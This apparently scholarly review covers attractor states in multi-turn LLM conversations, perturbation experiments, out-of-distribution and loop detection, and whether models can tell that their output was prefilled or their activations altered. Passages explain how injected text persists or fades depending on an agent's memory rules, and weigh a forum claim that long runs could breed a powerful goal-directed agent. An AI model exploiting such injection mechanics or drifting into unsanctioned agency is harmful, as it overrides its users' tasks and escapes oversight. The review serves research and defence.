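In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and free college. The debate format does not in itself make returning to an earlier message a good reply. One speaker supported a position and the other opposed it. The speakers were copies of one model in self-play and different models in mixed play. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that differences in manner would stand out from differences in subject. They used the last reply as the endpoint.

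The self-play debates started close together and moved apart, each towards a region typical of its model. Ko and Geiping measured how separate these regions were with a *basin separation score*. This is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their centre. All eight models they scored were above 1, which they take as a sign of separation. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

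However, the score cannot fall below 1. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models' endpoints and D is the distance between their centres, the definition works out as

S = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Even in Gemini's score of 4.08, the distance between the centres contributes only 1.09, while the spread of its nearest rival, GPT-4o mini, contributes 1.99. The score therefore cannot establish whether the regions overlap. A low score does not prove that they do, because in 384 dimensions two widely spread sets of endpoints can still be easy to tell apart.

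Other results support the claim better. Ko and Geiping measured how well the endpoints cluster with a silhouette score, which compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.066 when they grouped the endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. The clustering by model is weak, but it would rarely arise by chance. The regions also remained when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates returned to similar regions when repeated with three random seeds.

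These regions are broad. Between the first and last turns, the spread of a model's replies across topics shrank for three models and grew for the other five. So most of the models ended in a recognisable way, but their debates did not become more alike overall.

Mixed play is a continuous disturbance, because a different model writes every second message. Across 17 pairings, the two endpoints were on average 24% closer together than the same models' self-play endpoints. Some of this difference is expected, because the last message of a mixed debate replies to the one before it, while the self-play endpoints come from separate debates. The models also moved by different amounts. On a scale where 0 is a model's own self-play endpoint and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved to 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano to 0.67, although GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes from a single partner. Haiku moved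 less than its partner in all five of its pairings, clearly so in four.

Grades from a separate model showed the same imbalance in the messages' style. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did in self-play, and its partners began to do so more than they had with their own copies. This pattern did not hold for opinions, where Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions while Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive one. The overall tone still became friendlier. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, although half the speakers were told to oppose.

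### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known pattern of this kind appeared in conversations without a task between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it in its 2025 report on the model as a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, though the label may not fit anything beyond the text. According to Ko and Geiping, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols as their vocabulary shrank. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* reproduces late messages that contain little more than a folded-hands emoji and stage directions for silence. A conversation that began with new sentences can therefore end close to a repetition loop.

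Accounts differ on how often this happened. Ko and Geiping put it at more than 90% of self-conversations, and the forum post at about 100%. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on later tests with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, reports lower figures. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Opus 4, but in only about 35% of conversations, compared with 72% for the smaller Sonnet 4. Conversations can also take up the theme without reaching the final stage. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* mentions some that ended naturally after the models discussed consciousness and thanked each other. How common the pattern seems depends on the opening instruction, the length of the conversation and what counts as an instance.

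Later Claude models settled on other subjects. Opus 4.6 talked mostly about whether its own statements were a performance, and Haiku 4.5 talked mainly about the conversation itself in about half of its conversations. Ko and Geiping found that Haiku 4.5 did the same in debates. Because the two set-ups are so different, this is good evidence that the habit comes from the model rather than the prompt.

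One explanation is that the copies amplify a small bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which usually end in caricature. In a conversation, each copy would return a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If each message strengthened this tendency by, say, 5%, it would be more than four times as strong after 30 messages. This explanation predicts a steady increase from one message to the next, which researchers could check in the transcripts.

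Drift can also show up in a model's activations. Ko and Geiping cite *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), in which Lu and colleagues identified a direction in activation space along which models move away from their usual assistant persona during long conversations. The movement was most noticeable when the models reflected on themselves or talked with vulnerable users. Since the Claude conversations were full of self-reflection, the same drift may have contributed to them. To show that this drift leads to an attractor, researchers would still have to find where it stops and test whether a conversation returns there after a disturbance.

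### Movement and escape

In the single-author preprint *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much inserted text it takes to move a settled run. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, adding up to 120 tokens at each step. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens from a late stage of another run, so the insertion looked like a plausible continuation and contained no command. Kaplanski then sorted the last 4,000 characters of every run into one of 12 clusters and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that had the same opening.

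About 40 tokens, or two sentences, were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from their twins, and at 400 tokens the share was 67%. The 40-token estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the experiment used only five families of prompts. Random sampling alone led undisturbed twins to different clusters 35% of the time, so 40 tokens raised the rate by only about 15 percentage points, and 400 tokens raised it by 32. Off-topic text had little effect at any length.

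A run may change cluster when text is inserted and later return, or it may drift away for unrelated reasons. Kaplanski therefore counted a departure as lasting only if the run changed cluster at the insertion and was outside its original cluster at the end. In this experiment, software kept only the last 12,000 characters of context. Of 200 runs that received 400 inserted tokens, 69 changed cluster at once. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 were in a third one and 13 had returned to the original.

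That makes 56 lasting departures, or 28% of runs. Kaplanski gives a figure of about 36%, which must be based on different clusters, because only 34.5% of the runs in this count moved at all. Both figures are far below the 67% of runs that ended apart from their twins. The stricter measure can also miss real escapes. A 400-token insertion fills less than half of the 4,000 characters that determine the cluster, so a run could change course without immediately changing cluster.

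Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history in the context and extended it to longer insertions.

| Inserted tokens | Changed cluster at once | Outside the original cluster at the end | Still in the same new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The second and third columns count only runs that changed cluster at once. With full history, lasting departure passed 50% at about 400 tokens and levelled off between 75% and 80%. Fewer runs stayed in the particular cluster they had jumped to, so a long insertion is better at moving a run out of its original cluster than at keeping it in a chosen one. The variety of the inserted text also mattered, since lasting departure fell to between 54% and 58% when Kaplanski filled long insertions with one passage repeated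 many times.

### Why the rule for keeping context matters

Kaplanski attributes the difference between the two experiments to memory, which is plausible but not established by the comparison at 400 tokens. With a limit of 12,000 characters, the inserted text drops out of the context 10 to 15 steps later, and the model goes back to what it would have written anyway. At insertion, however, the context held about 10,000 characters and the new text added about 1,600, so the software had not yet deleted anything, yet 34.5% of runs jumped at once in one experiment and 68% in the other. In both experiments, about four in five of the runs that jumped ended outside their original cluster. Differently drawn clusters may explain much of the gap. Kaplanski did not test insertions longer than 400 tokens with limited memory.

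A second set of experiments, with 50 runs per condition, separates the effect of the rule from that of the model more clearly. In some loops, each output replaced the whole context, as when a system keeps only its latest summary. Kaplanski either wrote 200 tokens of foreign text into the context or showed them to the model for one step and then removed them.

| Loop | Text written into the context | Text visible for one step |
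|---|---|---|
| Continue, keeping earlier text | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replacing earlier text | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replacing earlier text | 92% | 12% |

Each figure is the share of runs that ended in a different cluster from their twins. The replacing loops have very high figures in the first column because the inserted text became the model's entire context, so those figures are not good evidence that the loops are fragile. After one step of exposure, the same loops were the least affected. The 36% for the loop that kept its earlier text is about the same as the share for undisturbed twins in the main experiment.

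The same model can therefore look fragile or robust depending on what the surrounding software keeps. This matters for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. If an agent regularly compresses its history into a summary, hostile text replaces the original task if it gets into the summary and disappears if it doesn't. Limited memory also removes corrections. Kaplanski recommends that tests of prompt injection record both whether the agent obeys at once and whether the effect persists several steps later. Even an injection that affects only one step can do harm, because the agent can delete a file and then return to its task.

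The percentages themselves may not apply to such agents. Kaplanski worked mainly with one small, older model and repeated part of the work on gpt-4.1-nano. The model's only instruction was to continue the text, so following a long insertion was a reasonable response, not a failure to protect a goal.

### Does a long enough run produce a powerful agent?

The forum post *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough* proposes an attractor far more dangerous than any in these experiments. In its example, a capable model writes as a team of helpful scientists. Some of the characters, or parts of them, are slightly more goal-directed and aware of their situation than others. If these characters or parts have more influence over the next token, they may take up more of what the model represents at the following step. Over a long run, this selection would leave a single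 powerful agent in control of the output, whatever the original prompt. The post expresses low confidence in these intuitions and assumes that the text does not deteriorate in quality.

The post concedes that an ideal predictor would not behave this way. Suppose that, given the text so far, there is a 1% probability that it comes from a world with such an agent. Some next tokens would raise that probability and others would lower it, but if the tokens come with their correct probabilities, the average does not move:

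Σ p(x) · P(agent | x) = P(agent)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. Any tendency towards agents must therefore come from systematic errors in the model or from a decoding method that changes the probabilities. The post argues that small errors in the same direction would accumulate as the model reads its own output.

The experiments support that premise. Paraphrases, debates and self-conversations all drifted in consistent directions, and so did properties such as toxicity in the telephone game. But the experiments give much less support to the idea that the direction is always the same. Opus 4 often moved towards consciousness and gratitude, Nemotron towards emphatic agreement, and paraphrases towards a pair of stock phrasings. Conversations that end in emoji and silence are moving away from planning and control. Haiku 4.5 is the closest match, because its remarks about the conversation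 show some awareness of the situation and spread to its partners, but making such remarks is still far from pursuing a goal.

None of these studies scored goal-directed behaviour, and their runs lasted 15 to 80 steps, mostly with small models. They are evidence against a universal pull towards agents in models of that kind, but they provide little evidence about a much more capable model over a much longer run. One commenter on the post thought the mechanism was plausible but mostly irrelevant, because people would deliberately run models as agents long before one emerged by accident.

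## Internal signals that text is unfamiliar or not the model's own

A program can detect a repetition loop by comparing strings and a multiplication error by redoing the calculation, but no such outside check exists for text that is merely unlike the training data. Researchers have therefore looked for signals in the model's own probabilities and activations. The simplest detector would flag any text whose probability falls below some threshold, but it would miss loops because a loop is among the most probable texts a model can write.

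### Why the likeliest text is not a normal one

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences. Someone who flips the coin 100 times will therefore get between 5 and 15 tails about 94% of the time.

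Average surprise separates the two cases. A head has a surprise of 0.105 nats and a tail 2.303, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats per flip. A sequence with ten tails averages exactly that, while 100 heads average only 0.105. In information theory, the *typical set* contains the sequences whose average surprise is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

|−(1/n) ln p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H| ≤ ε

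With ε = 0.11, the set contains every sequence with 5 to 15 tails and excludes the sequence of 100 heads. A detector that checks only for low probability would rate 100 heads as the most normal result.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applied this idea to language, arguing that what people write usually carries about as much information as a reader would expect. Text that is highly probable at every step carries almost no information, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to explain why greedy decoding and beam search produce flat, loop-prone output. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) plots a model's entropy as it continues the words "The cat". Entropy stays within a band while the continuation is coherent, drops below the band when the text starts repeating, and rises above it when the text turns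 to gibberish. A detector would therefore need both an upper and a lower limit on entropy.

The lower limit depends on which entropy the detector uses for comparison. Unlike the coin's bias, a model's predictions change as it generates text, as if each head made the coin more biased toward heads. Suppose that after a long run of heads the coin lands heads with probability 0.999. Another head then has a surprise of 0.001 nats, against an entropy of 0.008 nats, and the next 100 flips will all be heads with probability 0.90. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes that the most probable sequence is typical only when the entropy is extremely low. A loop lowers the entropy that far, so a detector that compares surprise with the model's current entropy doesn't flag it.

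A decoding experiment shows the same weakness. Typical sampling prefers tokens whose surprise is close to the current entropy. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) tested it on four sizes of GPT-2 with prompts that already contained repetition. The repetition rate was 37–61%, slightly higher than with top-p sampling. Removing only tokens below a fixed probability lowered the rate to 11–37%.

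The detector could instead use the entropy of ordinary text as a fixed reference, but text that is typical for the model may not be typical for people. Ahmed and Singh cite a bound on the gap between a model's average surprisal on real text and the entropy of the text it generates. Even if the model's predictions are off by only 0.0001 nats per token, the bound allows a gap of about 4.8 nats per token for a 1,000-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000. This is a worst case, but it means an accurate model's typical set can differ from that of the language it learned.

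### What likelihood tests can guarantee

Researchers first found this problem in image models. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles that assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, even though it never generated a house number itself. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that such models give higher likelihoods to simpler images, whatever they show. A sentence repeated fifty times is also very simple, so a language model may give it high likelihood even if it is unlike the training text.

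Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether batches of images belonged to a model's typical set. They estimated the model's entropy from its average surprise on the training images, then flagged any batch of new images whose average surprise was too far from that estimate in either direction. They used held-out images to set the margin so that about 1% of normal batches were wrongly flagged. The test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten.

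The test failed when unfamiliar images had about the same average surprise as the training images. One of the models, PixelCNN, predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token. When it was trained on pictures of clothing, its average surprise was about the same on pictures of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each. A monitor for a single conversation can't average over a batch.

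Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains why models give outliers high likelihoods. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start by observing that a model's most probable region and its typical set may not coincide, so high likelihoods for outliers need not mean that the model is badly calibrated. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the model. They argue that an image of a house number should have zero probability in a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, and that the model wrongly gives it more.

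A very small error can make a model assign every impossible image a higher probability than any real one. Suppose there are a million real images, each with probability one in a million, and 10,000 impossible images that never occur. If a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the impossible images, each of them gets a probability of 0.00000100 and each real image gets 0.00000099. The model's average log loss on real images rises by only 0.01 nats, and only 1% of its samples are impossible images.

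Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, one could remove one sequence with ten tails from the set and add 100 heads. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, but 100 heads would now count as normal.

Their most general result is that any detector that reduces an input to one score does no better than chance against some unfamiliar sources. For example, a storyteller might be meant to choose among a million equally probable bedtime stories but always tell the same one. That story is as probable as any other, so no test based on the probability of a single story can reveal the fault, though someone who hears the story twice will suspect it. A detector therefore needs some assumption about what kind of abnormality to look for.

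*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for continuous data, even when the density model is perfect. Stretching or squeezing the measurement scale changes which points have high density, though the objects being measured stay the same. The argument applies to detectors that fit a density to a model's hidden states, but not directly to tokens, because relabelling a text leaves its probability unchanged.

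### Detectors for language models

Detectors of unfamiliar text often work well in practice, but the same detector can fail on some sources. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles, then tested it on Reddit stories, chat dialogues and articles from other publishers. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar example higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The perplexity of the model's summary had an AUROC of 0.91 on the Reddit stories but only 0.42 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For CNN articles, the model often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, even if it has nothing to do with the article.

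Ren and colleagues got much better results from hidden states. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over a text to get one vector z, and summarised the training texts by the mean μ and covariance Σ of their vectors. The Mahalanobis distance

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the training texts vary little. Applied to the model's summaries, it scored 0.94 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Subtracting the distance to the vectors of general web text raised this to 0.96. But when they tested a translation model on legal text, no detector scored above 0.51. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

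Averaging token features over a text also discards information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-token example. In familiar texts, one token has the features (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts combine (1, −1) with (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish them. The paper's detector learns which tokens to weight. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar articles, it wrongly accepted 4.67% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. On translation, this rate fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%.

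Perplexity still carries some information about familiarity. Hofmann and colleagues found that it beat the Mahalanobis distance on average for Pythia-160M, a small language model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a strong correlation between a model's perplexity on a set of statements and how often their word sequences occurred in its training corpus. Perplexity is misleading when one text is simply more predictable than another. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that detectors of machine-written text based on raw perplexity wrongly flag some human writing. Adjusting for the model's expected perplexity removed this bias but made the detector worse at recognising text from different models.

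All these detectors look for unfamiliar material, which may contain no mistakes. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to next-token predictions and reports that they detect false statements in reasoning with strong accuracy, without extra training or repeated sampling.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, propose a signal for loops that doesn't depend on how confident the model is. They treat the full list of next-token log-probabilities at each step as a point in space, so a generated text traces a path. They measure the share C(r) of pairs of points that lie within a distance r of each other. If C(r) grows roughly as rᵈ, the exponent d is the path's *correlation dimension*. A path that keeps returning to the same few kinds of predictions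 has a lower dimension than one that wanders through many.

In a sample run, entropy fluctuated well before the loop, and the share of distinct word pairs fell only once the repetition was visible. The correlation dimension stayed stable during normal text and then dropped sharply. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also adjusted the temperature at every step to hold entropy constant. At 1 nat, 95% of ordinary runs still collapsed, so text can degenerate even when its entropy does not fall.

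### Simulating a character or acting as one

In each case, a researcher or a program outside the model computes the signal, so these cases count as detection only in the weaker sense. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signals that also affect the model's behaviour, in an experiment designed to test a popular view of what language models are.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, argues that a pretrained model has no identity of its own, only the ability to produce any of the characters in its training data. It can continue a romance novel, a legal brief or an argument between strangers. On this view, post-training selects one of those characters, the helpful assistant. If that is all post-training does, the assistant's words should have no special status for the model compared with the user's.

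*‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, a forum post, criticised this picture. It predicted that the models of the time would drift away from their training data fairly quickly when they ran on their own output. Future models would probably be able to recognise that they were reading text by a language model, according to the post, and this might make them behave strangely, for example by imitating earlier models whose outputs had ended up in the training data.

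Asvin G. and Lindsey contrast simulation with what they call *enaction*. In pretraining, a model's predictions never change what it reads next, so it gains nothing from distinguishing its own text from other people's. Post-training usually adjusts only the assistant's side of a conversation, and often rewards results rather than accurate prediction. A post-trained model might learn to use the fact that its outputs become its next inputs. If so, it should be more certain when it continues its own text, and more of what it will write should be determined in advance.

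### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token when generating its own chat replies and 1.74 when reading ordinary web text. The web text also differed from the replies in style and lacked chat formatting, so the gap does not measure the effect of authorship alone.

The five-model comparison described in the first section, which included Llama, held more of this constant. Llama processed every answer in three formats, as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and without chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three, and the gap between its own and other answers was widest in the assistant's turn. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's result can't be explained only by its answers being easier to predict.

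The pretrained version of Llama showed no such gap when it read the same answers, but this comparison is incomplete because the post-trained version had written them. A separate experiment largely addresses this problem by having each model read text that it had generated itself. The experiment used checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from every training stage.

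| OLMo-3 checkpoint | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
| After preference training | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower in all three, by a wider margin |

The effect appeared before the model had learned from any of its own text, since the first two stages of post-training used off-policy data. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a possible cascade in which training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in that role, its replies then contain fewer surprising tokens, and the low surprise makes its next predictions even more confident.

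The gap also widened with model size, from almost nothing in the smallest models to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. The paper's abstract describes entropy as three to four times lower on a model's own text across all size classes, which does not fit the near-zero gap in the smallest models.

When all five models were instructed to write as a pirate or a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. When Llama read text it had written, its entropy was lower if the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest if both were the default assistant.

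These results make it harder to detect loops from entropy. If a looping token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy is 0.056 nats, which is higher than Llama's median in normal chat. A fixed threshold taken from web text would therefore flag almost every ordinary reply. A detector could instead measure entropy over a longer stretch of text, since a normal reply should include some uncertain choices and a tight loop would not. However, Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test their models on loops.

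### How surprise changes the next prediction

To find out what lowers the entropy, the researchers kept a context fixed and changed only the next token. Llama first produced its probabilities, with entropy H. They appended one of 20 tokens, from the most probable to much less probable ones, noted its surprise S, and measured the entropy again. Across many contexts, the relative change was roughly

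ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + b

The first term is positive when a token is more surprising than expected. The sensitivity a was similar for the pretrained and post-trained models on web text and for the post-trained model in chat. The intercept b was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative for the post-trained model in chat.

The drinks example from the first section shows the difference. The entropy was 0.80 nats, and the surprise was 0.36 for "tea" and 2.30 for "soup". Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.2.

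| Next token | Entropy afterwards if b = 0 | Entropy afterwards if b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| "soup" | 1.10 | 0.70 |

With b = 0, the unexpected word makes the next prediction less certain. With the negative intercept, certainty increases even after "soup", though by less than after "tea".

When a model samples at temperature 1, the average surprise of its tokens equals its entropy, so the first term averages zero and b alone sets the average change. This agrees with another of their measurements, in which the pretrained model's entropy stayed roughly flat when it generated text at temperature 1, rose at a higher temperature, and fell at lower temperatures, where sampling favours unsurprising tokens.

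The negative intercept can't hold throughout a whole reply, because if every token halved the entropy, the entropy would fall to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the chat condition only at the point where the reply begins. A large drop there may be partly due to the first word settling how the answer will start.

The formula describes a correlation between surprise and later entropy, so the researchers also intervened on the activations. They grouped Llama's hidden states by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group, which gave a curve ordered from low to high surprise. Steering the activations towards the high-surprise end raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards the low end reduced it, by roughly the difference in surprise they had aimed for. When they applied the same procedure to the model's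 internal signal for its own entropy, the output entropy changed by at most 0.06 nats over a range of 0.93.

This makes surprise a case of detection in the stronger sense. An unlikely token only increases the model's uncertainty, which may help it leave a bad course but doesn't identify a better one. In a loop, the same mechanism would do harm. A looping token with a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01 nats, below the entropy of 0.056, so the first term is negative and each repetition should make the model more certain of the next.

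The activations also seem to hold information about who wrote the text. When Llama read its own replies, the curves for surprise and entropy pointed in directions nearly perpendicular to those for replies by a small Qwen model in the same chat format. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how the model computes this difference. The computation could depend on style, typical opinions or a comparison with what the model had been about to write.

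### Text that departs from the planned topic

Some evidence supports the last of these possibilities. The researchers gave the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. In all eight cases, the post-trained model chose the same topic far more often than the pretrained one and named fewer different topics, so its choice was largely settled before the first word.

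They then forced a different topic by prefilling the start of the model's answer. They paired each open request with a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. The words "Haggis is" naturally start an answer to the specific request, but they are an intrusion after the open request if the model was about to write about another food. In all eight pairs, the post-trained model's entropy over the next 300 tokens was higher after the open request, where the prefill conflicted with its likely choice. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the plotted results and the abstract agree on this direction. The pattern reversed in the pretrained model, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down an otherwise open-ended answer.

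### How the model decides that a reply was prefilled

In their last experiments, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to report on its own state, which the earlier experiments had not required. They told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the question, check its answer for signs of prefilling, and finish by saying whether it had been prefilled.

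A transformer stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values for the user's question with those from the paired question, without changing any visible text. For example, if the model had freely chosen to write about pizza, the stored keys and values could now be those for "describe haggis". In all eight domains, this swap led the model to report a prefill that had never happened, counting a domain if the swap worked at any one of several moments. When the researchers made the swap at the first generated token, it worked in five domains.

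The reverse change, which made the stored question match the inserted topic, lowered the model's detection of real prefills. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model initially gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the change, this probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

The change worked even when the answer was already complete and the model was just starting to analyse it, so the verdict can't depend only on a record made while the model was writing. It depends at least partly on a comparison, made after the answer is complete, between the answer and the stored question. A person might similarly conclude that someone had altered an essay because it doesn't answer the question set.

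Asvin G. and Lindsey also checked whether this comparison uses the surprise signal. They split the effect of the altered question into a component along the surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. The remainder reproduced the whole effect, while the component along those directions left the verdict unchanged. The model's greater uncertainty after foreign text and its statement that a reply was prefilled thus come from different mechanisms, so one could fail while the other works.

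The model's explanation may not match either mechanism. In one sample transcript, it correctly reported a prefill and said it could tell because the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had told it to look for changes of style, but the intervention shows that a mismatch with the question can determine whether it reports a prefill.

The forum post's prediction was partly right. Large post-trained models do respond differently to text from other models, and Llama could report an inserted opening when asked. The experiments found no sign that models imitate their predecessors as a result. But they used open models well behind the best of their time, several used Llama alone, and the prompts were simple questions. Agents constantly switch between their own words and text from files, websites and tools. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test either signal on text whose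 source changes every few lines.

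## Can models say that their output was altered?

A model's claim that someone changed its answer may be based on its own state, on an odd word that any reader could see, or on a question that invited the claim. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by changing activations, replies and written reasoning, then checking the models' statements about the changes.

### What makes a report evidence

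*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must run inside the model and not through text the model has already written, because an outsider could reach the same conclusion by reading that text. The model must also represent the fact about its state before putting it into words. A model that someone has pushed towards the word "love" may answer "I am thinking about love" without having first represented that fact. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

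To test the other three, a researcher makes a known change, so that the model's report can be checked against it, and runs the same conversation without the change as a control. The false positive rate is the share of controls in which the model still reports a change. Without this rate, a model that always answers "altered" would look perfect, because it catches every alteration. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of altered cases in which the model reports a change and the share of unaltered cases in which it doesn't. A model that always answers "altered" scores 50%, the same as random guessing, while one that reports 34% of alterations with no false positives scores 67%.

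To rule out the possibility that a model infers the alteration from the visible text, researchers need a further test that changes only the activations and keeps the words fixed. Editing the words can't provide this test, because the software then recomputes the activations from the new text, leaving no trace of the deleted words. The model can at best estimate how likely it would have been to write the edited text.

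### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's method, concept injection, is a form of activation steering. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding this direction to the model's activations in another context makes the concept active without changing the text.

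In one experiment, researchers explained the procedure to the model, told it that half the trials would contain an injection, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and reported an injection of the right concept before mentioning the concept in any other way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

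Opus 4 did about as well, but among the other Claude models, more capable ones did not reliably do better. Models with no post-training often reported injections that had not happened, and none of them detected real injections more often than it raised false alarms. Even Opus 4.1 usually failed. After "ocean" was injected, one reply denied any injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

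In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically said it was an accident. That answer alone proves little, because anyone reading the text could see that the word was unrelated to the sentence.

Lindsey then injected the matching concept into the activations over the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and in the published examples it made up a reason for having thought of the word. To control for the effect of any disturbance, Lindsey also injected the concept of some other word. Injecting the matching concept later, over the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The change was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models.

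The words were the same in every condition, so the different answers must come from differences in the activations before the prefilled word. Like the swap of stored questions in the previous section, this is evidence that the model checks its output against an earlier internal state, but it does not establish exactly what the model checks. The injection may have created a false record of what the model was about to say, or it may have changed what the model associated with the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when the model reconsidered it. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model could copy it correctly and still process it as if it were about bread.

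The check is also easy to fool. After the injection, the model's answer about where the word came from was wrong, even though it depended on the model's internal state, as an introspective report should.

### Questions that invite a yes

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections can push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO" as the next token. Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96 on the logarithmic scale models use, so "YES" had a probability of about 2% if these were the only options. A strong injection at the earliest layer raised "YES" by 3.19. Compared with the scores without an injection, this looked like detection with 97% accuracy, although "NO" still led on average.

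The same injection raised "YES" by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a general bias towards "yes".

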